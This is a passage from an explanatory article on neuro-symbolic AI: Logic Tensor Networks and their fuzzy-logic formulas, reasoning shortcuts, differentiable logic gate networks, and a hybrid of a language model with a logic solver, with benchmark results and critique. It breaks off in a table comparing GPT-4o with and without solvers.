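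The gradient of the rule's truth value is 0.57 with respect to the value for Kim's smoking, 0.07 for Lee's and −0.47 for Sam's. Gradient descent therefore raises Kim's value and lowers Sam's, since either change makes the rule truer. Only a separate axiom that Sam smokes, if the user has entered one, holds Sam's value in place. Training makes these corrections by adjusting the weights of the smoking network. The same network computes the values for everyone, so a correction for Kim also changes the values for people who resemble Kim.

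An LNN would have inferred a lower bound on Kim's smoking here, whereas an LTN draws no conclusion and adjusts numbers until the facts and rules fit as well as possible overall. In the experiment with 14 people, two smokers did not have cancer, although one axiom stated that smoking causes cancer. Training slightly altered the facts about those two. The rule about smokers' friends, which many of the given facts contradicted, remained partly unsatisfied.

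### Which formulas let the correction through

Van Krieken and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of formulas. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images. For the rest, it had axioms such as "if two images show the same digit and the first is a zero, the second is a zero". Labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy, so any formulas that led to a lower score did harm. In one series of tests, the researchers changed only the formula for "for every":

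| Formula for "for every" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Product, computed as a sum of logarithms | 96.3% |
| The average above, with p = 2 | 96.2% |
| Gödel (smallest value) | 86.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 78.2% |

With the Gödel formula, training corrects only the case where the axiom is least true, which may well be a real exception. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a raven covered in red paint. Training on the axiom "all ravens are black" would change only the network's description of that bird, which was already accurate.

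The Łukasiewicz formula has vanishing gradients because, with n objects, its slope is nonzero for only 1/n! of possible inputs. That is half of them for two objects, one in six for three, and about one in 3.6 million for ten. Where the slope is nonzero, it is 1 for every object at once, so the correction is very large.

Implication has a different problem. Suppose an axiom says that all ravens are black, and the network classifies an object as a raven but not as black. Training can raise the object's score for "black" or lower its score for "raven". Most things are not ravens, so lowering the "raven" score is usually right. But the Gödel implication has zero slope for its premise, so it can only raise the conclusion. It reached 90.5% accuracy, and only 5% of its corrections, by size, went in the right direction. The product implication can correct both sides. It reached 96.3% accuracy, and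 98% of its corrections to premises and 73% of those to conclusions went in the right direction.

The product family was the only one that worked well when the researchers took every formula from the same family. But on a second set of axioms, about digits that add up to nine, accuracy fell to 20.3% when they combined the product AND and OR with formulas from other families. The Łukasiewicz AND and OR reached 97.0% in their place, since a flat region matters less with two inputs than with thousands. The best result, 98.0%, required both sets of axioms and a mixture of families. Ladder networks, an older method without any logic, had already reached 98.9% with 100 labelled images.

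Badreddine and colleagues chose the product connectives and the p-averages, then fixed the cases where these still fail. The product AND has zero slope when both inputs are 0, OR when both are 1, and IMPLIES when the premise is 0 and the conclusion is 1. In the averages, the slope of the root grows without limit as the sum under it approaches 0. Their "stable product" configuration avoids these cases by adjusting each input a before applying the formula. It replaces a with (1 − ε)a + ε to keep it above 0, or with (1 − ε)a to keep it below 1, where ε is a tiny number. With ε = 0.001, "0.5 AND 1" comes to 0.5005 instead of 0.5, so the formula is no longer strictly a t-norm. This small error seems acceptable because the adjustment keeps training from breaking down.

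### The cost of checking every combination

An axiom about two people has one instance for every ordered pair, so 14 people give 196 instances and a thousand people give a million. An axiom about three people, such as "a friend of a friend is a friend", has a billion instances for a thousand people. A Logic Tensor Network (LTN) stores the instances in an array with one axis per variable, so memory use grows as fast as computing time.

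An LTN limits the number of combinations it evaluates in three ways. First, it samples a small random batch at each training step. A batch of 64 images has 4,096 pairs, however large the full collection is. Second, diagonal quantifiers pair lists row by row instead of forming every combination. In the addition task, a batch of 32 first images, 32 second images and 32 sums could form 32,768 combinations, but the LTN builds only the 32 that match. Third, guarded quantifiers include only the combinations that meet a condition. If the sum must be 3, for example, only four of the 100 possible pairs of digits qualify.

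With these limits, a test step on one-digit addition took 3.4 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the ordinary network. Van Krieken and colleagues report a larger difference over a whole training run, which took 1 hour and 52 minutes with axioms and 35 minutes without them.

Sampling makes the logic less exact, because an axiom's truth value changes from batch to batch. Axioms that say "there is" are affected most. One of van Krieken and colleagues' axioms was that every digit has a partner with which it adds up to nine. In a batch of 64 images, the chance that some digit lacks a partner is only about 1.2%. The problem is much worse for the axiom "everyone has a friend" in a population of 10,000 where each person has a single friend. A batch of 64 would nearly always leave out a given person's friend, and training would then push the network to predict a friendship that doesn't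 exist with someone in the batch.

### What a reader can check afterwards

The axioms of a logic tensor network (LTN) are as readable after training as before, and the network gives a truth value for each. Users can also query formulas that were not among the axioms. For example, Badreddine and colleagues trained an LTN on data from 200 crabs with the axiom that no crab is both blue and orange, and the truth value of "every blue crab is orange" fell towards 0 during training.

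The answer to such a query holds for one trained network and may not follow from the axioms. Badreddine and colleagues demonstrate this with the axiom "A or B". A doesn't follow from it, since B alone could be true. But if both values start at 0, gradient descent raises them together until both are 1. This happened in all ten runs, so a query would have wrongly suggested that A follows from the axiom. They instead search for a counterexample by training the network to make A false while keeping the axiom's truth value at or above 0.95. This search found the case where only B is true. A search that finds no counterexample is weaker evidence, because gradient descent can miss one that exists.

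The predicates are harder to check because they are still opaque networks. The axioms shape their weights only during training, so the networks can violate the axioms on new data.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can satisfy every axiom while its predicates mean something other than their names. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses this failure, known as a reasoning shortcut. Its main example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. In training, the car's network gets camera images and the correct action, but no labels for lights or people. The car can stop at all the right moments even if the network classifies pedestrians as red lights. If engineers reuse that network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians.

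In such a case, a scene can show an empty road, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. For the empty road, the network has to output "neither", or the car would stop. For each of the other three scenes, it can output "light", "pedestrian" or "both", since all of them lead to stopping. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every action right, and all but the one that identifies every scene correctly are shortcuts. More images of the same kind don't rule out these 26 shortcuts, because all 27 ways fit them perfectly.

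Training the same network on a second task can rule out some shortcuts. Suppose that it also trains on the ambulance's rule, "in an emergency, stop only for pedestrians". It must then identify pedestrians correctly in every scene, which leaves only 4 of the 27 assignments. One is correct, and the other three are shortcuts that are wrong only about whether there is a red light when a pedestrian is present.

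Marconato and colleagues measured how often shortcuts occur in digit addition. Using training data with every combination of digits, they collected 30 LTNs that had learned the task almost perfectly, and all 30 had learned shortcuts. The number fell to zero when the same network read each image separately. Two images of a 7 must add up to 14, so the network has to read each of them as 7. Badreddine and colleagues' digit network also reads the images one at a time. Street scenes don't come separated in this way, because the light and the pedestrian appear in the same image.

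Even separate reading fails if the training data have gaps. If 2 only ever appears together with 6, the network can read them as 3 and 5 and still get 8. Marconato and colleagues built such a case by training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight of even digits and eight of odd ones. They scored the sums and the digits by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, and tried several remedies on the LTN:

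| Remedy | F1 for the sums | F1 for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Network must be able to redraw the image | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Labels for some of the digits | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Reward for using all digits equally often | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Labels and reward together | 98.2 | 98.6 |

The first row is the most worrying because the network got nearly all the sums right but almost every digit wrong. No remedy worked alone, and the best combination needed some of the labels that the axioms were supposed to make unnecessary. In a separate test with three pairs of digits, an LTN trained on sums and products together reached an F1 of 98.3 for the digits, compared with 0 when trained on sums alone and 78.1 when trained on products alone.

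The fault also occurs without fuzzy logic. Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with four actions to predict and 21 concepts such as "the road is clear". It scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

Later work has clarified the problem but not solved it. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, conclude that changing the architecture is not enough to avoid shortcuts, and that finding a remedy without costly labelling remains an open problem. Their overview, revised in August 2026, also covers methods that accept the ambiguity and try to make the model's confidence reflect it, for instance by training several networks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026)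 traces shortcuts to symmetries in the axioms, such as the interchangeable roles of lights and pedestrians in "stop for either". It proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so a proposed shortcut is easy to verify, but no known method can quickly rule out shortcuts for every large set of axioms. Finding the smallest repair is also computationally hard.

### Predicting business processes in 2026

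*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (De Santis, Park and Zanichelli, March 2026) shows that applying axioms to real records can cause other problems. The task is to predict how a case will end from its first few events, using four logs: one on sepsis patients in hospital, two on loan applications and one on traffic fines. The rules came from experts or from automatic analysis of the logs. An illustrative rule is that patients over 60 who don't get antibiotics within two hours of surgery develop complications.

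Shortcuts of the previous kind are less of a danger here, because ordinary code computes the patient's age and the waiting time, and the network supplies only the final prediction. But the network can still easily satisfy the example rule in full by predicting complications for everyone, which would make its predictions useless.

De Santis and colleagues counter this in two stages. For the first five rounds of training, the labelled data count for 80% of the objective and the rules for 20%. They then score each rule by multiplying its average truth value s by e^(−λv), where v is the variance of its truth values across cases and λ is 1 or 2. A rule with s = 0.9 and v = 0.05 scores about 0.86 at λ = 1. They drop the rules that score below a threshold and train the network for another 50 rounds with the rest.

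The table gives F1 scores on cases later than those in the training data. The underlying network is a transformer, the type also used in large language models.

| Log | Longest case | No logic | All rules, one stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 13 events | 73.8 | 19.2 | 75.6 |
| Loans 2012 | 40 events | 51.9 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| Loans 2017 | 20 events | 70.7 | 66.1 | 72.2 |
| Traffic fines | 10 events | 67.3 | 41.8 | 67.7 |

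Adding all the rules at once made every result worse. On the sepsis log, accuracy fell to 22%, as one would expect if the network gave nearly every patient the same, usually wrong, answer. The two-stage method beat the plain transformer on all four logs, but by less than two points on three of them.

The gains were larger on a second test, to which the researchers had added cases that follow the rules. On the sepsis log, where only 4% of the training cases followed them, F1 rose from 74.7 to 87.4. On the other three logs, it rose by about 1.6 to 8.6 points. However, this test favours the rules because they agree with the correct answer in the added cases.

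The one-stage version lacks both the 80/20 weighting and the removal of rules, so the study does not show which of them accounts for the method's results. There is some reason to doubt that the removal step helps, because the score rewards a rule for being consistently true, and a rule that the network satisfies trivially is always true.

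## Networks that learn which logic gate each neuron is

Logic gate networks learn their logic from labelled examples, whereas LNNs and LTNs start from logic that somebody has written down. The user supplies the examples and chooses the number of neurons, and gradient descent then picks a gate for each neuron.

Learning the gates is useful when nobody can write down the rule, as with deciding whether a grid of pixels is a 7. An LTN leaves the pixels to an ordinary, opaque network. But if the pixels and the answer are all 0s and 1s, some circuit of two-input gates maps one to the other, and the only difficulty is finding it.

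There are far too many possible circuits to try one by one. The larger of the two networks that Petersen and colleagues trained on MNIST has 384,000 neurons, each with 16 possible gates, which gives about 10^462,382 combinations according to *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025). Gradient descent avoids that search, and on a small problem it can find an exact answer. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained a circuit on the Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live or die on a grid, and the circuit reproduces the game's rules perfectly.

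### Inputs and wiring

The network accepts only 0s and 1s, so its makers first have to convert the data. An attribute with a few possible values gets one bit for each value, so a color that can be red, yellow, green or blue becomes four bits, exactly one of which is 1. A brightness between 0 and 1 gets one bit for each of several thresholds. With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0.

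Petersen and colleagues used these three thresholds for their smaller networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so three thresholds produce 9,216 bits. Their larger networks used 31 thresholds, or 95,232 bits per photograph.

Every neuron in the first layer takes two of these bits as input, and every neuron in a later layer takes two outputs of the layer before. The pairs are random, set before training, and never change. The connections have no weights. A layer of 8,000 neurons has about 32 million possible pairs of outputs, and the next layer uses only 8,000 of them.

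Petersen and colleagues chose the connections at random and kept them fixed for two reasons. Learning the wiring would require a further relaxation, which they thought would make the results worse, and earlier research had found that random fixed connections work well in ordinary networks too. In their own tests, the method of picking pairs made little difference as long as it didn't pick only neighbours. Random wiring also saves memory, because the computer can recreate all the connections from one starting number and needs to store only the four bits per neuron that specify one of 16 gates. The differentiable logic network (DLN), which *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) presents as a generalisation of the 2022 design, learns both the connections and the thresholds.

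With fixed wiring, training can change a neuron's gate but not its two inputs. If only one input is useful, the best gate may be the one that passes it on and ignores the other.

### How a neuron settles on a gate

Each neuron has 16 adjustable numbers, w₁ to w₁₆, one for each gate. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σ e^(wⱼ)

The sum runs over all 16 gates, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1, whatever values training gives the w's. The neuron's output is the average of the 16 relaxed gates, weighted by these probabilities.

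For example, a neuron might have inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 after training has pushed 13 of its gates close to probability 0, leaving AND, OR and XOR.

| Gate | Relaxed output | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| OR | 0.86 | 0.2 | 0.172 |
| XOR | 0.62 | 0.7 | 0.434 |
| Whole neuron | | 1.0 | 0.63 |

Now suppose the loss would fall if this neuron returned a higher value. The slope of the neuron's output with respect to wᵢ is pᵢ times the difference between that gate's output and the neuron's. For OR this is 0.2 × (0.86 − 0.63) = 0.046, for AND it is −0.039, and for XOR it is −0.007. Gradient descent therefore raises the number for OR, lowers the one for AND, and lowers the one for XOR slightly. The next example may favour another gate, but over many examples the gates that do better than the current blend gain probability and the others lose it. A gate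 whose probability is already near 0 is unlikely to recover, because pᵢ multiplies the slope and makes its corrections tiny.

The neuron also sends a training signal to the neurons before it. In this example, its output has a slope of 0.45 with respect to the first input and −0.30 with respect to the second.

Each neuron's 16 numbers start as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the neuron initially gives some gates somewhat more weight than others. If all 16 were equal, the neuron would return 0.5 for any inputs, because the set contains the negation of every gate, and a gate and its negation average to 0.5. New neurons are close to this state, which is part of why deep networks of this kind are hard to train.

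Training takes a lot of computation because each neuron evaluates 16 formulas, and the usual measure of a network's size doesn't reflect this. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) explains that a layer of w neurons has 16w trainable numbers, but researchers report its size as w because one gate per neuron remains after training. At 16 per neuron, the network with 384,000 gates had about 6.1 million numbers to train. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, by Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), cuts the sixteen numbers per neuron to four, but *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) still builds on the original blend of 16 gates.

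### From gates to an answer

Petersen and colleagues divide the last layer into equal groups of gates, one group for each class. For example, a network that sorts images into ten classes with 1,000 output gates has 100 gates in each group. The network counts the 1s in each group and chooses the class with the highest count, a step called the group sum. If each class had only one gate, several classes would often tie, because a gate returns only 0 or 1.

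During training, the outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the network adds them up instead of counting. It then divides each sum by a fixed temperature τ and applies a softmax to turn the ten results into class probabilities. The loss compares these probabilities with the right answer.

The sums are divided by a temperature, τ, because large groups of gates produce large sums. Suppose the two leading classes have sums of 60 and 50. Without the division, the softmax would make the first class e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second. If the first class is correct, the loss is almost 0 and the network learns almost nothing more from the example, even though the wrong class still has a sum of 50. With τ = 10, the ratio is e, or about 2.7, and training continues to widen the gap. Petersen and colleagues used a temperature of 10 for the MNIST network with 800 output gates per digit and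 about 33 for the one with 6,400. After training, the temperature doesn't affect which class the network predicts, because dividing every count by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

### Replacing each blend with one gate

Discretisation keeps the likeliest gate at each neuron and discards the other 15. The neuron in the example becomes an XOR. Its outputs for definite inputs change as follows:

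| Inputs | Blend during training | XOR after discretisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The changes here are small, and Petersen and colleagues observed that most neurons end up close to a single gate. All their reported accuracies are from discretised networks.

Yousefi and colleagues later tested how far this holds by training six-layer networks of the original kind on eight image datasets. Discretisation lowered accuracy from 98.33% to 98.16% on MNIST and from 52.04% to 50.72% on CIFAR-10. But in a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, 49.81% of the neurons, mostly in the early layers, had not settled on a gate. Their probabilities were still spread over the 16 gates about as evenly as an untrained neuron's.

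When training leaves a neuron with no clearly dominant gate, discretisation assigns it whichever gate is slightly ahead, so the finished circuit shows a definite AND or NOR even though the result was close. This problem may have been much smaller in the image networks of 2022, which had only four to six layers.

### The MONK problems

The smallest tests in the 2022 paper used three artificial problems. They were the basis of what the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MONK's Problems* (1992) calls the first international comparison of learning algorithms. Each problem has 432 possible cases, described by six attributes such as head shape, body shape and jacket colour, and the task is to say yes or no to each case. The correct rules are known, and a copy of the data on the hosting site Hugging Face lists them:

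- MONK-1: the head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red.
- MONK-2: exactly two of the six attributes have the first value on their list.
- MONK-3: the jacket is green and the figure holds a sword, or the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal. In the training data, 5% of the answers are wrong.

Petersen and colleagues encoded the attributes as 17 bits and trained six-layer networks with 144 gates for the first problem and 72 for each of the others.

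| Problem | Logic gate network | Ordinary neural network | Decision tree (C4.5) | Rule learner (CN2) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.1% |
| MONK-2 | 90.9% | 100% | 70.4% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| MONK-3 | 97.7% | 93.5% | 100% | 89.1% | 97.0% |

MONK-2 is awkward for methods that look for if-then rules, because "exactly two of six" takes 15 rules, one for each pair of attributes. The logic gate network did far better on this task than the decision tree and the rule learner. It also handled the wrong answers in MONK-3 better than the ordinary network did.

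The results give weaker support to the claim that training can find the circuit. All three problems have an exact and fairly short logical answer, but on two of them the average network did not match it. The random wiring may be the cause, since a layer of 12 neurons has few combinations of inputs and the right ones may not have been among them.

### Digits and photographs

On MNIST, logic gate networks were about as accurate as ordinary neural networks and classified images much faster. The table gives the time to classify one image on a single processor thread.

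| Network | Size | Accuracy | Time per image | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small | 118,282 weights | 97.92% | 14 µs | 0.3 hours |
| Ordinary, large | 22.6 million weights | 98.40% | 2,200 µs | 0.4 hours |
| Logic gates, small | 48,000 gates | 97.69% | 0.6 µs | 1.8 hours |
| Logic gates, large | 384,000 gates | 98.47% | 7 µs | 5.3 hours |

The large logic gate network was about 300 times as fast as the large ordinary one and took up 188 kilobytes instead of 86 megabytes. FINN, a network designed for speed with single-bit weights, is a fairer comparison. It reached 98.40% accuracy with 5.28 million binary operations per image, about 14 times as many as the logic gate network used. Some slower networks were more accurate, including one that reached 99.2% using numbers of a few bits each.

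Photographs were much harder. Petersen and colleagues reduced the number of levels for each colour value, normally 256, to 4 or 32.

| Network | Colour levels | Size | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 12.6 million weights | 50.79% |
| Logic gates | 4 | 48,000 gates | 51.27% |
| Logic gates | 4 | 512,000 gates | 57.39% |
| Logic gates | 32 | 1.28 million gates | 60.78% |
| Logic gates | 32 | 5.12 million gates | 62.14% |
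| Ordinary, taught by a stronger network | 256 | 1 million weights | 65.8% |
| Ordinary, taught by a stronger network | 256 | 31.6 million weights | 74.3% |

On images with the same coarse colours, even the smallest logic gate network was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. The best ordinary networks of a comparable type were much more accurate, but they had the full colours and other advantages in training, such as altered copies of the images. Adding gates eventually improved accuracy only slightly, with an increase from 1.28 to 5.12 million gates raising it by 1.4 points and lengthening training from 24 to 90 hours.

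These results are from 2022, and accuracy on photographs has since risen a great deal. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) attributed the earlier low accuracy to random wiring, which kept the networks from learning how neighbouring pixels relate. They reached 86.29% by applying small trees of gates across the whole image.

### Built for speed

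The stated aim of the 2022 paper was fast inference, meaning little computation for each answer after training. Ordinary networks multiply and add numbers with many digits, and a processor needs many logic gates for each of those operations. A discretised logic gate network avoids this because its neurons are operations that the processor performs directly. Processors also work on 64 bits at a time, so the program can pack one bit from each of 64 images into a single number and apply a gate to all 64 images in one instruction. This lets a single core evaluate around 250 gates per clock cycle, and the small MNIST network classifies over a million images per second.

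Petersen and colleagues measured accuracy, speed, memory and training time, but did not test whether a person could read the circuits. The MONK problems would have suited such a test, because their circuits had at most 144 gates and a reader could have compared them with the true rules.

Later papers claim that these networks are readable. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) calls networks of logical operations an interpretable framework, and Nguy and Wasilewski, in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks Based on Fuzzy Łukasiewicz T-norm*, credit them with "symbolic interpretability". Each neuron in the finished network does have an exact truth table, which a neuron in an ordinary network lacks. Unlike an LNN's neurons, though, the gates have no assigned meanings, so a reader still has to work out what each one represents.

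### Which gates training chooses

The 2022 paper comes closest to giving evidence about readability when it counts the gates in one trained network, its smallest for CIFAR-10, which has four layers of 12,000 neurons.

| Layer | Gates that stand out |
|---|---|
| First | AND, OR, NAND, NOR |
| Second and third | A, B, NOT A, NOT B |
| Fourth | XOR, XNOR |

The two constant gates are rare and do not occur in the last layer. Petersen and colleagues also note that implications are infrequent.

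That last finding is weak evidence against reading the network as a set of if-then rules. A rule such as "if the jacket is green and the figure holds a sword, answer yes" needs only an AND gate in the group for "yes", not an IMPLIES gate, because the step from that gate to the answer is the "then". A circuit can also express "A implies B" as "(not A) or B", which is how Miotti and colleagues write it in their list of gates.

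The XORs are a more serious obstacle. When an output gate is an AND, both inputs count in favour of the class. With an XOR, the first input counts in favour if the second is false and against if the second is true, so neither input counts for or against the class on its own. Expressing "A XOR B" takes two if-then rules, "if A and not B" and "if B and not A". An XOR of four conditions takes eight rules, and one of ten takes 512.

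The inputs of these XORs are also complicated conditions. An output gate in a four-layer network can depend on 14 other gates and 16 bits of the image, which the random wiring may have drawn from anywhere in the photograph. The group sum then adds up 1,200 such gates for each class. Petersen and colleagues regard each gate as a separate piece of evidence. On that view, the network's answer is a tally of 1,200 small formulas, none of which settles it alone. A person could check any one formula by hand, but would find it much harder to explain in a sentence why the tally was higher for "cat" than for "dog".

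The pass-through gates in the middle layers shorten the formula. If a neuron in the third layer only copies one of its inputs, everything that feeds the other input drops out of that branch, halving its size. Petersen and colleagues suggest that these gates let the network express simple relationships in fewer layers than it has.

Forbidding XOR and XNOR might also make the circuits more readable. Petersen and colleagues tried smaller sets of gates, though they don't report which ones, and the full set of 16 performed better in every setting.

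A count from one network, which classified only about half of its photographs correctly, is weak evidence, and later counts differed. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues started every neuron with a probability of about 90% for the gate that copies its first input, and many neurons in the trained network still had that gate. Yousefi and colleagues added random noise to the choice of gates during training. In their 12-layer network for the same photographs, the noise spread the gates far more evenly over the first 11 layers than the original method did. The last layer consisted mostly of "always true" gates, which add a fixed amount to a class's count whatever the image shows. The mix of gates depends partly on how the network was trained, so readers can't take it as a description of the logic in the data.

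## The case for keeping logic outside the network

Solvers, which are programs that apply the rules of logic exactly, have existed for decades, so a network that learns its own gates is relearning what they can already do. In August 2025, Chen built one model with logic inside the network and one hybrid that paired a network with a separate solver, and concluded that the hybrid approach is the better route to general logical reasoning, meaning deduction about any subject.

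The argument for a separate solver starts from two faults in language models. These models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought, but the answer can contradict the steps. In one published example, the steps supported "no" and the model answered "yes". Even when the answer follows from the steps, nobody can tell whether the model used them to reach it. A solver has neither fault, because its answer depends only on the premises it receives.

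### A gate with four weights

Instead of blending 16 gates, each neuron in Chen's network computes its output from four weights:

c = σ(w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab + w₄)

Here a and b are the inputs. The sigmoid σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and it returns 0.5 for an input of 0. To discretise a neuron, Chen computes its output for the four possible pairs of definite inputs, replaces every output above 0.5 with 1 and the others with 0, and looks up the gate with that truth table. With weights of 4, 4, −9 and −2, for example, the neuron becomes an XOR:

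| a | b | Weighted sum | Output in training | After discretisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 |

The first test trained one neuron to learn each of the 16 gates from its truth table. Both designs always succeeded, but Chen's formula took 63.9 training steps on average and the blend of 16 took 163.4. Chen's formula may be faster because it only has to get four sums on the right side of 0. Both designs also used the same learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and that rate may have suited one of them better.

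The second test used two standard datasets. Breast Cancer has 286 patients, and the task is to predict whether the cancer returns. Adult has 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Network | Breast Cancer | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| Logic gate network | 76.1% | 84.8% |
| Chen's network | 78.6% | 84.8% |

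The 2.5-point lead on the Breast Cancer dataset is small, equal to about seven people even across all 286 patients. Still, the results suggest that Chen's network is reasonably representative of gate networks in general, which is all the comparison requires.

### A language model with a solver

The hybrid model, LLM-SS ("LLM-Symbolic Solver"), answers yes-or-no questions in three stages. First, Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023, writes premises, which may be plain statements ("a spider has 8 legs") or conditional ones ("if an animal has 6 legs, it is not a spider"). Next, CodeQwen1.5-7B, a model made for writing code, translates the premises into the notation of Clingo, a solver for answer set programming. In this kind of programming, the user states facts and rules, and the solver searches for solutions that satisfy them. Finally, Clingo derives the answer.

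In that notation, "If Sam owns more than five cows, then he is rich" becomes:

`rich(sam) :- no_of_cows_owned(sam, Number), Number > 5.`

The sign ":-" means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and".

A single misplaced symbol makes a Clingo program fail, and earlier systems that translated sentences into code failed often. Chen therefore uses a separate program to check the language model's translation as it is written, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The program blocks every token that Clingo's grammar doesn't allow at that point. This keeps the syntax valid but doesn't ensure that the code means the same as the sentence.

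Chen tested LLM-SS on StrategyQA, a set of questions such as "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?" To answer this one, a system has to supply the dates of both lives and the rule that a teacher can't train someone born after the teacher's death.

| System | Language model | Accuracy | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no solver | Llama2-7B | 60.6% | 0.6% |
| LLM-SS | Llama2-7B, then CodeQwen1.5-7B | 54.5% | 1.5% |
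| Faithful-CoT, an earlier hybrid system | GPT-4 | 54.0% | not reported |
| LLM-SS without the grammar constraint | Llama2-7B | 48.5% | 17.8% |

Accuracy was six points lower with the solver than when Llama2-7B answered by itself. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced the questions, reports that always giving the more common answer scores 53.9% on its test set, while people score 87%. Chen doesn't say which part of the dataset was used, but if its answers were similarly balanced, 54.5% is barely better than guessing.

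The failure rate was 1.5% with the grammar constraint and 17.8% without it, but the two versions also used different translators, so the table doesn't isolate the constraint's effect. Assuming unanswered questions were counted as wrong, the unconstrained version was right on 59% of the questions it answered, against 55% for the constrained one, so many of the programs that no longer crashed seem to have returned wrong answers.

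Chen blames the translation, since Llama2-7B gathers facts in both set-ups and Clingo makes no mistakes. Some errors came from inconsistent names, because the solver can't compare "1519" in one premise with "16th century" in another. Other translations contained words that appeared nowhere in the premises. Incomplete premises may also be a cause. In plain chain-of-thought the model can draw on knowledge it never wrote down, but Clingo has only the written premises, so it would fail on an incomplete list even if the translation were perfect.

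### Why the hybrid approach still looked better

Chen's conclusion rests on three arguments about the designs, and none of them depends on these scores.

One argument for keeping logic outside the network is that it is easier to read there. The Breast Cancer network has five layers of 128 neurons, or 640 gates. Nobody can follow a line of reasoning through all of them, even though anyone can look up what a given gate is. By contrast, a Clingo program for a single question has a few lines, each corresponding to a sentence.

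Another argument is that a gate network gives up the language model's knowledge. Language models store a vast number of facts and can pick out the relevant ones, but a gate network replaces their architecture and so loses these abilities. Enlarging it might recover some of them, but a network of millions of gates would be even harder to read. This is the strongest part of the case, because better training wouldn't remove the conflict between making a network large enough to hold knowledge and keeping it small enough to read. A hybrid system avoids the conflict by leaving knowledge to the language model and handling logic in a separate component. It also improves whenever someone swaps in a better language model.

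The last argument is that integrative models have a limited track record. Chen writes that, as of August 2025, they had not been extended to natural-language data and could handle only classification tasks with few features. LNNs and LTNs also need formulas in advance, and nobody can write these for every subject a person might ask about.

### Where the comparison is weak

The two models never ran on a common benchmark. Chen defends this by arguing that neither could do the other's task, and that the comparison is more about legibility and retained abilities than accuracy. That is fair, but it means the experiments give the conclusion little support. The gate network matched or beat its rivals on one dataset and came within 0.1 points of the best on the other, while the hybrid system did worse than the same language model without a solver.

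Chen also uses a single model to represent each approach, and argues that the conclusions follow from features that all models of that kind share. But the 640-gate argument depends on gates that have no assigned meanings, unlike the neurons in an LNN. The argument about lost knowledge also fits LTNs poorly, because an LTN can use any network for its predicates. De Santis and colleagues, for example, used a transformer.

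Chen judges the legibility of the two models by different standards. In one model, Chen counts every gate between input and answer, but in the other, only the part that runs after two language models with about seven billion weights each have finished. Chen accepts that the language models are opaque and compares them to human memory, because people call an argument logical if its conclusion follows from its premises, without asking how the brain retrieved them. The analogy works for the premises, which a reader can look up. It works less well for the translation, because a reader has to compare code with sentences to check it and, by Chen's diagnosis, most of the errors occurred there.

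Nobody tested how well readers understood either model. Chen marks the 640-gate network as interpretable in the results table but says in the discussion that it realistically isn't. The number of gates is also a rough measure, since some trained gates only pass a value on.

### Solvers with stronger language models

The language models in Chen's test were small and already old by August 2025. The general method is older still. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, among its early examples. The natural test of the hybrid case is therefore whether stronger models fix the translation.

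With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the answer depended on the task. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared direct chain-of-thought with code that a solver runs:

| Task | Chain-of-thought | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, hard | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| Zebra puzzles, easy | 77.9% | 96.4% |
| Word problems with large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
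| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% |

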